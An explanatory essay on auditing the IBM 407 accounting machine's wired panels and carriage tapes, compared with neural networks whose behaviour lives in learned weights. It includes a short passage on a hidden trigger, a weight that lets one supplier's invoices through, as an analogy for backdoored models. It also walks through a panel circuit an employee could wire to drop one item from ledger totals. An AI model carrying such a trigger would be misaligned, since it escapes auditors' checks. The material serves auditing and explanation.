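# What the IBM 407 can and cannot teach auditors about AI whose behaviour lives in learned weights

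## What is being compared, and what does an auditor need from each?

The IBM 407 Accounting Machine was an office machine that read punched cards, added up the figures on them and printed the results. IBM introduced it in 1949 and marketed it until 1976, and it was the last of the company's electromechanical accounting machines, according to Columbia University Computing History's *IBM Tabulators and Accounting Machines*. It read 100 to 150 cards a minute, kept its totals in counters made of gears, and printed lines of up to 120 characters. Businesses used such machines for invoices, payrolls and stock reports. The armed forces used them too, and the U.S. Navy's *USN Machine Accountant Training* (1966) taught enlisted "machine accountants" to run them for payrolls, stores and personnel records. The 407's job depended on a removable board of wires, the control panel, and a punched loop of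 paper, the carriage tape, which together set what it did with each card and where on the form it printed.

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which nobody wrote. It has little in common physically with a 407, but its weights serve the same function as the 407's wired panel, which is to set the machine up for a particular job. When IBM (1959) introduced its 1401 computer to customers who knew wired panels, its manual called this function "control" and listed it among the basic functions of any data processing machine. The 1401 used a stored program instead of a panel, and the manual described loading a program as equivalent to inserting a panel. Loading a file of weights is similar, because a different file gives the network a different job while the program that runs it stays the same.

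A configuration is the set of settings people choose to make a general machine do one particular job. A model's weights also determine what a general machine does, but nobody chose them the way somebody chose every wire on a 407's panel. An auditor can inspect every wire and every weight, but it is much less obvious that inspecting the weights helps.

### A neural network, from one unit up

The basic part of a network is the unit, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. If the sum reaches a threshold, here zero, the unit outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

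Suppose a firm wants a clerk to look at some invoices before it pays them. Its rule is to hold every invoice of $5,000 or more, and to hold invoices from new suppliers from $2,000 upwards. One unit can do this. Its two inputs are the amount in thousands of dollars and a 1 or 0 for whether the supplier is new. Set the weights to 1 and 3 and the bias to −5:

| Invoice | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
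| $4,000, established supplier | (1 × 4) + (3 × 0) − 5 = −1 | 0 (pay) |
| $6,000, established supplier | (1 × 6) + (3 × 0) − 5 = 1 | 1 (hold) |
| $4,000, new supplier | (1 × 4) + (3 × 1) − 5 = 2 | 1 (hold) |
| $1,000, new supplier | (1 × 1) + (3 × 1) − 5 = −1 | 0 (pay) |

Here a person picked the three numbers. In training, a program sets them instead, by repeatedly running examples with known answers through the network and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

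Suppose the same unit starts with weights 1 and 0 and bias −5, and gets only two examples: a $4,000 invoice from a new supplier (hold) and a $4,000 invoice from an established one (pay). If the unit wrongly outputs 0, the correction adds a tenth of each input to that input's weight and a tenth to the bias. If the unit wrongly outputs 1, the correction subtracts the same amounts. The new supplier's invoice gives 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, so the unit wrongly outputs 0, and the correction changes the weights to 1.4 and 0.1 and the bias to −4.9. The established supplier's invoice then gives 5.6 + 0 − 4.9 = 0.7, so the unit wrongly outputs 1. The second correction returns the first weight to 1 and the bias to −5, and leaves the second weight at 0.1.

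So after each round of two examples, everything is back where it was except the weight for "new supplier", which has risen by 0.1. After ten rounds that weight reaches 1, the unit answers both examples correctly, and the adjustments stop. But the unit has not learned the firm's rule. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −5, it holds a new supplier's invoice only from $4,000 up and lets one for $3,000 through. Neither example covered that case, so nothing pushed the weight on towards 3.

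Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, used a correction rule of this kind. Modern networks arrange many units in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding the next. They also replace the abrupt jump from 0 to 1 with more gradual functions, so that the training program can calculate for every weight at once which direction of change would lower the error. Large language models have billions of weights, but the principle is the same and the problem with the $3,000 invoice remains.

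### What an auditor has to establish

*An Introduction to Mechanical Accounting Methods* (1955), a booklet on office machines, quotes Willard J. Graham, a professor of accounting at the University of Chicago, as saying that auditors should understand accounting machines "to check machine prepared records more efficiently". Checking records is a more modest aim than relying on the machine that produces them. Anyone who wants to rely on the machine has to establish that it does what it should, that it does nothing else, and that it is still the system somebody checked.

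To show that a system does what it should, an auditor needs a specification, a statement of what the system is for that is exact enough to check its behaviour against. The firm's rule about invoices is one. Punched-card departments routinely had something close to one. *An Introduction to IBM Punched Card Data Processing* describes settling the format of the printed report first, then wiring the panel from the report's design and the layout of the cards. Training requires examples and a measure of error, but it doesn't require anyone to write a specification first. As the two invoices showed, examples can agree perfectly with a specification and still leave part of it out. A chatbot may not have a full specification at all, because nobody has managed to define good advice as exactly as people can define a valid date in its output.

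"Nothing else" is the harder demand, because it concerns inputs that nobody thought to try. If the invoice unit had a third input that equalled 1 for one supplier number, with a weight of −1,000, it would let through any invoice from that supplier below about a million dollars and handle all other suppliers' invoices as before. That supplier number would be a hidden trigger, a rare input condition that switches on behaviour absent from ordinary use. The trigger could arise through fraud or by accident, and checks on the other suppliers would never reveal it.

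Even with the 407, identifying exactly what had run was a practical problem. Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 407 Accounting Machine* describes a stripped-down model that IBM offered as a printer for its 1620 computer, with relays that made it pause and held it to 100 cards a minute. Mike McCants, a programmer at Rice University, recalled helping to bypass the relays in 1963, about an hour after the installer had finished, using the documentation in the back of the cabinet. The change was harmless, but nobody would have found it by inspecting the control panel. Departments also kept panels wired for regular reports and swapped them in as needed, so an auditor had to know which panel a run had used.

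We ​ight files are easier to compare than wired panels. Comparing two panels meant following the wires, but a short program can compute a fingerprint of a weight file, and if two fingerprints match, the files are for all practical purposes identical. The fingerprint does not cover the software around the weights, though, and a company that offers a model over the internet can change that software or swap the file without its customers seeing the change.

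### Reading, testing and proving

There are three ways to find out what a system does. Reading means working out its behaviour from its internals. Testing means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. Proving, usually called formal verification for computer systems, means showing mathematically that the system meets a specification on every input in a stated range. An outsider who sees only the outputs can still do testing, which is then called black-box testing. Reading and proving require access to the internals, which for a network means access to the weights, or white-box access.

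Testing, reading and proof reveal different things about the trained invoice unit, which has weights 1 and 1 and bias −5. The unit passes a test on the two invoices used in training. Anyone who knows the rule can see the fault at once by reading the weights, because being new adds only $1,000 to a supplier's invoice when it should add $3,000. An attempted proof fails because the sum for a new supplier is the amount in thousands of dollars plus 1 minus 5, which reaches zero at $4,000 instead of $2,000. This also shows that the unit misses new suppliers' invoices between $2,000 and $4,000.

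The proof for the correct unit takes two lines. With an established supplier, the sum is the amount minus 5, which reaches zero at exactly $5,000. With a new supplier, it is the amount plus 3 minus 5, which reaches zero at exactly $2,000. These two lines cover every possible amount. Testing the same claim cent by cent for amounts up to $100,000 would take twenty million invoices. A 407 reading one card per invoice would have needed about three months, running day and night.

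For a single unit, proof is clearly the best method, but it covers only a description of the machine. A proof from a wiring diagram assumes that the relays close when they should, so it would have missed the fault behind McCants's afternoon in the back of the cabinet. If the specification is wrong, the proof will be wrong in the same way. Testing is cruder but runs the actual machine, including any dirty contacts. Reading depends on what the reader knows. IBM (1966) told students in *IBM Functional Wiring Principles*, "You must know what each hub is for", a hub being one of the holes that take the wires.

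### What "inspectable" can mean

"Inspectable" covers four properties of a configuration: the record is complete, a person can read it, each part traces to a requirement, and a change has only local effects. A system can have some of these without the others, so it is too simple to say that the 407's configuration was inspectable and a network's is not.

A record is complete if it and the machine it belongs to together determine what the machine will do with any input. A panel is nearly complete, but an auditor would also need the carriage tape and, on some machines, more than that. The U.S. Navy course describes switches on the 402, a sister machine of the 407, that let an operator change a line-by-line listing into a report of totals without changing the panel, so someone with only the panel could not tell which report was printed. *Business Systems With Punched Card Data Processing and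 System 3 Model 10* (1973) explains that the 402 also had hand-set levers to control the printing of zeros, which the 407 controlled electrically.

A weight file is complete in the same sense, with a similar reservation. It determines the output for any input by arithmetic, but only together with the network's fixed structure, the program that runs it and that program's settings. Programs that generate text often choose among likely words at random, but the source of the random numbers can be recorded as another setting. Anyone who has all of these has everything that determines the network's behaviour, although complaints that neural networks are black boxes often suggest otherwise. Any advantage a panel has for auditors must therefore come from the other three properties.

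Readability is the property most people probably have in mind. The holes on a 407 panel were grouped by function and had small white labels. The invoice unit is similarly readable because its inputs have names, but its numbers mean nothing individually. Weights of 0.37 and 1.11 with a bias of −1.85 give exactly the same decisions as 1, 3 and −5, because only the proportions matter. A reader therefore has to divide to find the $5,000 limit. Past the first layer of a network, the inputs have no names either, because they are only the outputs of other units.

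Traceability is the ability to link each part of a system to the requirement it serves, and each requirement to a part. In a simple example from IBM's manual, a wire runs from the hub for card column 56 to the hub for the third printing position because the report's design puts that character there. In the hand-set invoice unit, the 3 is there because the firm's two limits are $3,000 apart. In the trained unit, the corresponding number is 1, and no clause of the firm's rule requires it. Its history is fully known (ten corrections of a tenth each), but that history, like any training log, however detailed, explains how the number came about without linking it to a requirement.

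Locality means that a change to one part alters one identifiable piece of behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Removing the wire from column 56 removes one character from each printed line. Some panel wires affect several columns. In one of the U.S. Navy's examples, a wire from column 20 suppresses the printing of columns 21 to 25 on any card with a punch in column 20, though the wiring and the raised levers show which columns are affected. The invoice unit is less local than its size suggests. The first correction in its training was meant for one new supplier's invoice, but it also lowered the limit for established suppliers from $5,000 to $3,500. All invoices share the weight on the amount, so a correction to that weight cannot affect only one of them.

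Locality matters for testing as much as for repair. A punched card has 960 hole positions, which allow about 10^289 patterns, so nobody tested a 407 on everything it might read. An auditor could still learn a good deal from a modest set of test cards, because each column affects only what its wires connect it to, and unconnected columns do not need testing in combination. In a network where every unit in a layer takes in every output of the previous layer, an auditor cannot skip a combination on the grounds that its inputs are unconnected.

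## How did a control panel and a paper tape direct the IBM 407?

Suppose a wholesaler has punched five cards, one for each item sold, and wants the 407 to print two invoices from them. Columns 1 to 4 of each card hold the invoice number, and columns 75 to 78 hold the amount in cents.

| Card | Invoice | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2115 | $17.50 |
| 2 | 2115 | $18.20 |
| 3 | 2115 | $18.50 |
| 4 | 2116 | $18.60 |
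| 5 | 2116 | $10.00 |

Invoice 2115 should list three amounts and a total of $54.20, and invoice 2116 should list two amounts and a total of $28.60. The amounts and most of the wiring come from an example in IBM's wiring manual, which totals two clerks' sales in the same way.

A 407 had all the parts for this job but could not do it until someone wired its control panel. Circuits from the card reader, the counters and the printer ended in metal prongs behind the panel, and a wire in the panel joined one circuit to another. The manual compares this to a telephone switchboard, where an operator connects a caller to an extension by plugging in a cord. IBM began making its panels removable in 1928, according to Columbia University.

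### Holes, impulses and hubs

A card column has twelve punching positions. Ten of them stand for the digits 0 to 9, and IBM numbered the two above them 11 and 12. A digit takes one hole and a letter takes two. For example, A is punched as 12 and 1. A hole in the 11 position, also known as X, often marked a card as a special kind.

The 407 fed each card through two reading stations, 9 edge first. Each station had 960 brushes, one for every position on the card, and a brush made contact wherever it met a hole. A rotating switch for each column connected the twelve positions in turn, starting with the 9. When the switch reached a hole, it completed a circuit, and an impulse came out of that column's hub on the control panel. A 7 and a 2 produced the same kind of impulse, but the 7's came earlier. The rest of the machine ran in step with the reader, so the timing alone identified the digit.

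One wire could therefore carry any character. To print column 1 of the card at position 10 of the line, someone ran a wire from the reading station's hub for column 1 to the printer's hub for position 10. The first was called an exit hub because it sent out impulses, and the second an entry hub because it accepted them. Each of the 120 printing positions had its own print wheel, with 48 characters in twelve groups of four. The digit impulse turned the wheel to one of the groups. If the column held a letter, the impulse from its upper hole then selected a character within the group.

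At 150 cards a minute, a machine cycle took 0.4 seconds. Impulses went from the card to the print wheels in the first half of the cycle, and they came back from the print wheels to the counters in the second half. The counters then carried digits, and the wheels pressed against the paper.

The panel was a grid of 43 by 52 holes, called hubs. Most of the 2,236 hubs had a function, and the machine behind them contained about 900 relays. The panel was easier to understand than these numbers suggest, because many hubs did the same thing for different columns or printing positions. Anyone who understood one print entry hub understood all 120. Labels also made the panel easier to read, as they did on the older 403 pictured in *1950's tax preparation* (2017).

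Current can flow either way through a wire, which could cause trouble when wires branched. IBM's manual gives an example from another machine, a card punch whose panel supplies generated impulses. To punch the word "art", the operator wires a 12 and a 1 to one column for the A, and other pairs to the next two columns. To change "art" to "dart", the operator needs a 12 and a 4 in another column for the D. If the operator branches the wire from the 12, it also connects the 1 to the 4, and both columns receive a 12, a 1 and a 4. Each wire goes where it should, but together they form a faulty circuit. The manual's solution is a relay that keeps the two paths apart.

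### Thirty wires for two invoices

Apart from paper movement and the printing of zeros, the invoice job needs 30 wires, counting the short plugs that join neighbouring hubs.

| From | To | Wires | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading, columns 1–4 | Print entry 10–13 | 4 | Print the invoice number |
| First reading, columns 1–4 | Comparing entry, one side | 4 | Supply the next card's number |
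| Second reading, columns 1–4 | Comparing entry, other side | 4 | Supply the present card's number |
| Comparing exits, joined together | Minor program start | 4 | Start a total when the numbers differ |
| Second reading, columns 75–78 | Counter entry 6D | 4 | Supply the amount |
| Counter exit 6D | Counter-controlled print 39–44 | 6 | Print amounts and totals |
| Card cycles | Counter plus 6D | 1 | Add on every card |
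| Carry exit 6D | Carry entry 6D | 1 | Complete the carry |
| Program step 1 | Read out and reset 6D | 1 | Print the total and clear the counter |
| Negative balance off | Negative balance control 6D | 1 | Print a zero total as zeros instead of nines |

Counter 6D was one of the machine's six-wheel counters. Even the smallest 407 had 112 counter wheels in 20 groups of three to eight, and two groups could be wired together to hold a longer total. The second reading station had two interchangeable sets of exit hubs, so the invoice number could go to both the printer and the comparing unit without a branching wire.

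The 407 printed a zero in an amount only if separate short plugs on the panel gave it a path to the printer. These plugs were usually arranged to print zeros to the right of the first significant digit and suppress those to its left. Without them, the $10.00 on card 5 would print as a lone 1, an error somebody would notice on the first invoice.

### When the invoice number changes

The two reading stations held successive cards. While the machine read card 1 at the second station for printing and adding, card 2 was already at the first, so the 407 could find the end of an invoice before going past it.

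The comparing unit had a pair of magnets for each digit. One received the impulse from the first station and the other the impulse from the second. If both impulses arrived together, the digits were equal and the unit sent no impulse. When card 3 is at the second station and card 4 is at the first, the unit compares the last digits of their invoice numbers, 5 and 6. The impulse for the 6 arrives one step earlier, which moves a contact and sends an impulse from the comparing exit to the hub that starts a minor program.

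On the 407, a program was a series of cycles for printing totals. After printing and adding card 3, the machine stopped feeding cards and took one total cycle. During that cycle, the hub for program step 1 sent an impulse to counter 6D, which printed its total and cleared. Card feeding then resumed with card 4. The end of the deck triggered the second total.

The same arrangement could handle totals within totals. IBM's example uses three counters to total sales by salesman, office and state. A change of salesman starts a minor program, which takes one step and prints one total. A change of office starts an intermediate program of two steps, and a change of state starts a major program of three steps. The wholesaler could add another counter and more comparing wires to use the second level for a total per customer.

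Comparing only neighbouring cards works only if the deck is in order. If somebody swaps cards 3 and 4, the invoice number changes after the second card and after every later card. The machine then prints totals of $35.70, $18.60, $18.50 and $10.00. Each is a correct sum of the cards since the previous total, but none is the total of an invoice, even though the panel has no fault.

### Counters that start at 999999

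Columbia University Computing History calls the 407 "really just a big adding machine". It added with counter wheels, each marked with the digits 0 to 9 like a wheel in a car's mileage indicator. A wheel began to turn when a digit's impulse reached its magnet, and it stopped at the point in the cycle for 0. The impulse for a 5 came five steps before that point, so the wheel turned five steps.

An empty counter stood at 0 on the older 402 and 403, but at 9 on the 407. A 407 wheel that moved five steps from 9 finished at 4, one short of the right answer. The carry corrected this by having every wheel that had passed from 9 to 0 move its left-hand neighbour on by one. The leftmost wheel had no left-hand neighbour, so a wire on the panel took its carry round to the rightmost wheel.

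The sum of 999,999 and 1,750 is 1,001,749, but the six wheels of counter 6D cannot show the leading 1. During the invoice run, the counter adds that 1 back at the right-hand end, which gives 1,750.

| Cycle | Wheels before carrying | Wheels after carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 999999 |
| Card 1, $17.50 | 990649 | 001750 |
| Card 2, $18.20 | 002570 | 003570 |
| Card 3, $18.50 | 004320 | 005420 |
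| Total, prints $54.20 | – | 999999 |
| Card 4, $18.60 | 990759 | 001860 |
| Card 5, $10.00 | 002860 | 002860 |
| Total, prints $28.60 | – | 999999 |

The manual warns that without the carry wire every amount added would be one short. In this job the loss would occur only once per invoice, because the leftmost wheel passes from 9 to 0 only when the first amount enters the empty counter. The totals would be $54.19 and $28.59. A reader glancing at the printout could easily miss this fault, unlike the missing zeros. On the panel, the fault is one missing wire between two hubs, and a reader would have to know that a wire belongs there to notice it.

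### Totals built from what was printed

In the arrangement above, the counter adds up what the print wheels are about to print, rather than receiving the amounts directly from the card. In the first half of the cycle, the amount on card 1 passes from the second reading station through the counter's entry and exit hubs to the print wheels, which turn to 1, 7, 5 and 0. In the second half, each wheel sends an echo impulse, timed to the character it has reached, back along the wires to the counter, where it starts the counter wheels.

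This was a check built into the machine. The 407's list and total had the same source, whereas on a machine that reads the card separately for printing and for adding, a printer fault can produce a list of amounts that doesn't match its total. Suppose the print wheel for the tens of cents stops one step early on card 1, at 4 instead of 5. The invoice shows $17.40, the echo puts $17.40 into the counter, and the total is $54.10.

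That invoice adds up, but it undercharges the customer by ten cents. The echo guaranteed that the printed total agreed with the printed lines, but not that either agreed with the cards. To catch the error, somebody needed a figure from outside the machine, such as a control total worked out beforehand from the original sales slips.

The echo also cleared the counter after a total. All the wheels began turning at the time for 9, and each stopped when the echo of its printed digit came back. A wheel standing at 2 stopped at the time for 2, after seven steps, and so finished at 9. If the printer had printed some other digit, the wheel would have stopped in the wrong place and left a remainder that carried into the next invoice. The manual attributes the 407's unusual resting position of 9 to a "special checking feature".

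The check was optional. A set of hubs called direct entry disconnected the counter's entry from its exit and sent the card's impulses straight to the counter. A department needed this if it wanted totals without a list of items, because there were then no printed amounts for the counter to add. But the finished 407 panel in IBM's example prints every item and still adds directly from the cards. With a correct deck and a healthy machine, that panel and the one described here would print the same figures, so an auditor would have to inspect the wiring to see that only the one described here has the check.

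### Selectors and credits

So far the machine has treated every card the same way. Suppose card 5 is a credit for returned goods, and the wholesaler marks credits with a hole in position 11 of column 80. The panel must now direct the machine to add the amounts on ordinary cards and subtract those on marked ones.

A selector was a relay with three hubs on the control panel, labelled common, normal and transferred. At rest, it connected common to normal. An impulse to another hub, the pickup, energised a magnet, and the relay then connected common to transferred instead. Some pickup hubs accepted only the 11 and 12 punches, and others accepted any digit.

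To use a selector for credits, the operator removes the wire that connects card cycles to counter plus and adds four others. The first carries the card-cycles impulse to the selector's common hub. The second connects the normal hub to counter plus, and the third connects the transferred hub to counter minus. The fourth runs from column 80 at the first reading station to the pickup. It must start at the first station because the relay has to move before the card reaches the second.

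Counter wheels cannot turn backwards, so the 407 subtracted a number by adding its nines' complement, which is found by subtracting each digit from 9. The complement of 001000, or $10.00, is 998999. Adding that to the 001860 already in the counter gives 1000859. Carrying the leading 1 around and adding it to the rightmost digit gives 000860, so invoice 2116 now comes to $8.60.

If the credits exceeded the charges, the counter ended with a complement, which had a 9 in the leftmost wheel. The machine used that 9 to detect a negative total and convert it back for printing, provided the operator had also moved the negative-balance wire from "off" to "on". The leftmost wheel had to stay free of ordinary digits, so a six-wheel counter that subtracted was safe up to $999.99. If an invoice reached $9,000.00, the wheels would stand at 900000, and the machine would treat the total as a credit of $999.99.

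The counter in the IBM manual's example was chosen from past experience, because no clerk had ever sold more than $999.99 in a day. Nobody could find that reason in the panel's wires. Someone reading the panel could work out that totals above the limit would go wrong, but would have to ask the sales department whether such totals ever occur.

Selectors could also redirect printing. In another of IBM's examples, a utility company has gas and electricity cards in one deck, with an 11 punch in column 80 of the electricity cards. Both kinds have the amounts in the same five columns. A group of selector relays sends the electricity amounts to printing positions 20 to 24 and the gas amounts to positions 39 to 43. The effect of a wire from column 51 on this panel depends on column 80, so nobody can describe it without also tracing the selector's pickup.

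### Where the carriage tape comes in

The panel determined what appeared at each position along a line, but an invoice form also had a place for the items and, further down, a place for the total. The carriage, which moved the paper, used the carriage tape to bring the form to these places. The tape was a paper loop that turned in step with the form and had twelve lengthwise tracks, or channels, in which the operator could punch holes.

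An impulse from the control panel started a skip to a particular channel on the tape. The form then advanced until a hole in that channel came round, so the position of the hole determined where on the form the skip ended.

Suppose the wholesaler's form is six inches long, or 36 lines at the usual six lines to the inch. The tape needs a hole in channel 1 at line 10, for the first item, and a hole in channel 2 at line 30, for the total. A hole in channel 12 at line 28 marks the last line for items, so that a long invoice can continue on a second form. This run needs only two more wires on the panel. When the invoice number changes, one starts a skip to channel 2 before the total prints, and the other starts a skip to channel 1 afterwards.

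| Form | Line | Invoice number | Amount | How the paper got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2115 | 1750 | Operator set the form at channel 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 2115 | 1820 | Ordinary single space |
| 1 | 12 | 2115 | 1850 | Ordinary single space |
| 1 | 30 | | 5420 | Skip to channel 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2116 | 1860 | Skip to channel 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 2116 | 1000 | Ordinary single space |
| 2 | 30 | | 2860 | Skip to channel 2 |

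A ruled line on the form separates dollars from cents. The hole in channel 12 does not affect this run, because neither invoice has more than three items. It would affect an invoice with more than 19 items, but someone who looked only at this run's output could not tell whether the tape had the hole.

This division of labour was convenient because the operator could adapt to a form with the total box two lines lower by punching a new tape, without rewiring the panel. But it took both the panel and the tape to determine what printed where. The panel's wiring triggered a skip to channel 2, but only the tape showed that channel 2 was at line 30, and it didn't show what belonged on that line. With the wrong tape, a correctly wired panel could print the total across the customer's address.

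### What the panel and the tape left open

The panel and the tape account for every character on the two invoices, given the cards and a working machine. But the cards contributed more than figures. IBM's manual introduces the panel as the means of instructing the machine, then adds that "many of the instructions" depend on holes in the card. Once the selector is in place, a single extra hole in column 80 turns a charge into a credit. The panel is still a complete record because it determines what that hole does, but an auditor who had approved the panel would also need to know who could punch the hole.

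The counters could also carry over an amount from the previous job. If an earlier run stopped halfway through an invoice and nobody cleared counter 6D, the amount left in it would go into the first total of the next run. The first invoice could then be wrong even if the panel and the deck were correct, so the result also depended on the operator's routine for starting a job.

Hand controls were a clearer exception, because operators could move the paper themselves. IBM's *7400 Printer* (1960), a manual for a later machine with the same printing device, lists manual spacing, carriage restore and carriage stop among the carriage's operations. An operator who spaced the paper by hand without also moving the tape would put every later line in the wrong place.

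The 407s also differed from one another. The 112 counter wheels were a minimum, and customers could rent machines with more wheels or with extra features, such as address writing, for which IBM published a separate reference manual. A panel that relied on one of these features would fit a machine without it but would not do its job. To predict what a panel would do, an auditor therefore needed to know which features the machine had. IBM and the customer would both have had this information, but no one could get it from the panel.

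The effect of wear is harder to determine. The 407 represented each digit by the timing of an impulse within the cycle. If reading took half of a 0.4-second cycle, each of the twelve positions had about a sixtieth of a second. An impulse that came one position late would turn a 5 into a 4. IBM's *Customer engineering reference manual* (1953) devoted 33 pages to preventive maintenance and adjustments on the 407, so the company evidently expected the timing to need maintenance. IBM (1952) also gave its engineers a manual for a 407 test control panel. Its title suggests that the panel tested the machine separately from any customer's job. An auditor's test deck, by contrast, checked the machine and the customer's panel together.

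IBM rented the 407 in two models, one that fed 150 cards a minute and one that fed 100. The slower model still ran at 150 cycles a minute, but a relay blocked every third card feed, producing a rhythm that people described as "shrink-shrink-thunk". A folded punched card between the relay's contacts stopped the blocking, so the machine fed 150 cards a minute. This was a cruder version of the bypass that McCants recalled from Rice, and it needed no documentation. The invoices would have come out the same, but anyone who timed the machine would have known that something had changed.

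## What can be found out by reading a wired panel?

In 2017 Ken Shirriff, who restores old computers and writes about them, tried to work out what a control panel had been used for. The panel fitted an IBM 403, a machine related to the 407. A strip of embossed tape on it mentioned tax deductions and gave "year to date" as the meaning of one switch. Apart from this label and IBM's general manuals, Shirriff had only the wiring to work from.

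In *1950's tax preparation*, Shirriff describes following each wire from end to end and drawing all the connections as a diagram, which let him work out what the machine did with a deck of cards. The machine read seven fields from each card. The first, in columns 1 to 4, was an identifying number, and the machine added up five other fields over all the cards with the same number. When the number changed, it printed a line of totals and had a separate machine, the summary punch, punch them onto one new card. At the end of the deck it printed grand totals. The seventh field, in columns 14 to 17, went into a counter but was never printed, so Shirriff presumed that its total went onto the new card.

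With this much, an auditor could recompute the printed report from the cards by hand. But Shirriff could only guess what the numbers stood for. He thought that the identifying number belonged to an employee and that each card covered one pay period, but admitted that the number could equally belong to a division of a company, or that each card could cover a month. "Since there are no variable names, it is speculation", he wrote. He suggested that the five totals might be federal tax, state tax, social security, Medicare and retirement contributions. The Medicare tax began only in 1966, so that suggestion requires the panel to have been in use then or later. This is possible, since the labelling tape dates from after 1958, but the wiring can't confirm it. Even the connection with tax comes from the label. The same wiring would suit a firm that wanted to total five kinds of sales for each of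 its shops.

A switch on the machine determined whether counter 2B added a 2 or a 5. Shirriff could follow the wires that did this, but he could not find a reason for it. He assumed that the summary punch did something useful with the result, but the punch had its own control panel, which is missing. The same switch also turned one of the five totalled fields on or off. As with the switches on the 402, the panel does not show which setting the operator used.

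Careful reading can also go slightly wrong. Shirriff's summary of the panel lists counter 4D twice, once for the running sum of columns 14 to 17 and once as half of a joined counter holding another field's grand total. One counter could hardly do both, and the summary omits counter 6D, so one of the entries is probably a mistake. Anyone with the panel could settle this by looking at a few wires.

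### Following the wires backwards

Each printed figure depends on only a few of the tax panel's wires, even though the panel looks like a tangle. An auditor can trace the figure in printing positions 35 to 40 by following six wires from those positions back to the exits of counter 6C, then six more from the counter's entries back to the hubs for card columns 28 to 33. The figure is therefore a sum of the numbers in those columns.

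The auditor next needs to know which cards contribute to the sum. The impulse that starts printing a total comes from the comparing unit, whose two sides are wired from columns 1 to 4 of two neighbouring cards. So the sum covers consecutive cards with the same identifying number. Finally, the auditor checks the hubs that make the counter add or subtract, in case the counter skips some of those cards.

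A wired panel can be read because a hub does the same thing on every panel for that type of machine. Each hub has, in the words of IBM's wiring manual, "a specific purpose or function". A wire into the entry of counter 6C delivers digits to counter 6C, whatever the other wires on the panel do. Impulses normally run from exit hubs to entry hubs, so a reader can tell which end of a wire is the cause and which is the effect. Some hubs are connected behind the panel, but lines printed on its face show which ones. The main exception is a faulty circuit like the manual's "dart" example, in which branching wires carry an impulse somewhere nobody intended. All the wires in such a circuit are visible, but a reader has to know that branches can cause this fault.

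A panel's limited capacity also helps anyone trying to read it. When IBM (1960) introduced its 1401 computer, it explained that the "physical confines of the control panel" limited the programs of the older machines. This was a drawback for customers with complicated jobs, but it also limited how much work it took to read a panel.

Reading a panel could still take considerable work. A former IBM engineer, commenting on *1950's tax preparation*, remembered customers' panels with so many wires that they needed a cover twice the usual depth. The wires' colours helped little because they marked length. IBM's manual recommended colouring by function, but only on paper diagrams, with one pencil for printing, for example, and another for addition.

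Tracing can show that something is absent, which is hard to do by testing. Anything that changes what counter 6C adds must arrive at one of that counter's own hubs. If the auditor has accounted for every wire at those hubs, no other wire on the panel can make the counter skip a card or add the wrong column. The auditor can therefore check Section 1's demand that a system do "nothing else" by tracing a finite number of wires, at least for the part of the behaviour that depends on wiring.

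Tracing can also reveal behaviour that nobody intended. *Business Systems With Punched Card Data Processing and System 3 Model 10* describes a stock report that the IBM 402 prints from six kinds of card. Five kinds have an identifying hole, each in a different column, and each hole operates a selector. Cards for goods on order have no identifying hole. The same text explains that the impulse that makes the on-order counter add must pass through all five selectors in their resting positions.

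Anyone who follows that path backwards can see that the machine treats every card without one of the five holes as a record of goods on order. Suppose a punch operator forgets the hole in a requisition card, which records 100 units leaving the stockroom. The machine adds 100 to the goods on order and fails to subtract 100 from the stock on hand. It also adds 100 to the available stock instead of subtracting it, so that figure ends up 200 too high. A test with one correctly punched card of each kind would give six correct results and would not reveal this error.

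### An item that never reaches the total

The difference between reading and testing is even clearer when a panel is wired to deceive. Suppose the wholesaler's cards also have an item number in columns 5 to 8, and the wholesaler runs them a second time to print only the invoice totals for the ledger. On a panel wired honestly, a single wire from card cycles to counter plus makes counter 6D add the amount on every card.

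An employee replaces this wire with a circuit that leaves out item 5793. An accomplice then punches 5793 on the cards for certain goods, and the amounts never reach the ledger. This run prints no list of items, so nobody can notice the missing amounts by adding up the lines.

Most of the circuit comes from IBM's 1944 manual for the 405, a predecessor of the 407, which explains how to make a counter add only the cards for account 579. A digit selector supplies the impulses for 5, 7 and 9 to one side of the comparing unit, and the card's account number goes to the other. If any digit differs, the comparing unit sends an impulse that moves a selector. On a card for account 579, the selector stays at rest, and the add impulse passes through its resting contact to the counter.

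The employee only needs to take the add impulse from the selector's other contact. The counter then adds every card except those with the chosen number. A fourth digit requires one more position in the comparing unit.

| From | To | Wires |
|---|---|---|
| Digit impulse | Digit selector, common | 1 |
| Digit selector, 5, 7, 9 and 3 | Comparing entry, one side | 4 |
| First reading, columns 5–8 | Comparing entry, other side | 4 |
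| Comparing exits, joined together | Selector pickup | 4 |
| Card cycles | Selector common | 1 |
| Selector transferred | Counter plus 6D | 1 |

The 407 had the same kinds of parts, including a digit selector that, according to IBM's wiring manual, could supply chosen digits on every cycle. The manual also shows a 407 adding gas and electricity bills in separate counters by sending the card-cycles impulse through a selector, which is the step that matters most here. If the comparing unit had no spare positions, the employee could chain four selectors, one for each digit of the code, much as the stock report uses five. That version would need a digit selector for each column, so some machines might not be able to run it.

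Now suppose an auditor who knows nothing of this runs 200 test cards, with item numbers picked at random from the 10,000 possible ones. Each card has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of missing item 5793, so the chance that all 200 miss it is 0.9999^200, or about 98 per cent. The auditor would need about 6,900 cards for an even chance of including item 5793, and about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A 407 would take three hours and twenty minutes to process 30,000 cards.

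A deck with every item number once would be a better choice than random numbers, because it would be certain to include 5793. The machine could read the 10,000 cards in 67 minutes, though somebody would have to punch them first. But the employee could respond by making the circuit depend on two more digits from another field on the card. The complete deck would then need a million cards and take 111 hours to run. Each extra digit makes the complete test ten times longer and requires only three more wires.

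Those extra wires make the circuit easier to find by reading. The auditor starts at the counter plus hub for 6D, expecting a wire from card cycles, but finds one from a selector, which a counter that adds every card would not need. The selector's common hub leads back to card cycles, so the counter adds only when something has moved the selector. The selector's pickup leads back to the comparing unit, which has columns 5 to 8 on one side and the digits 5, 7, 9 and 3 on the other. Without running any cards, the auditor can now tell which item the counter leaves out.

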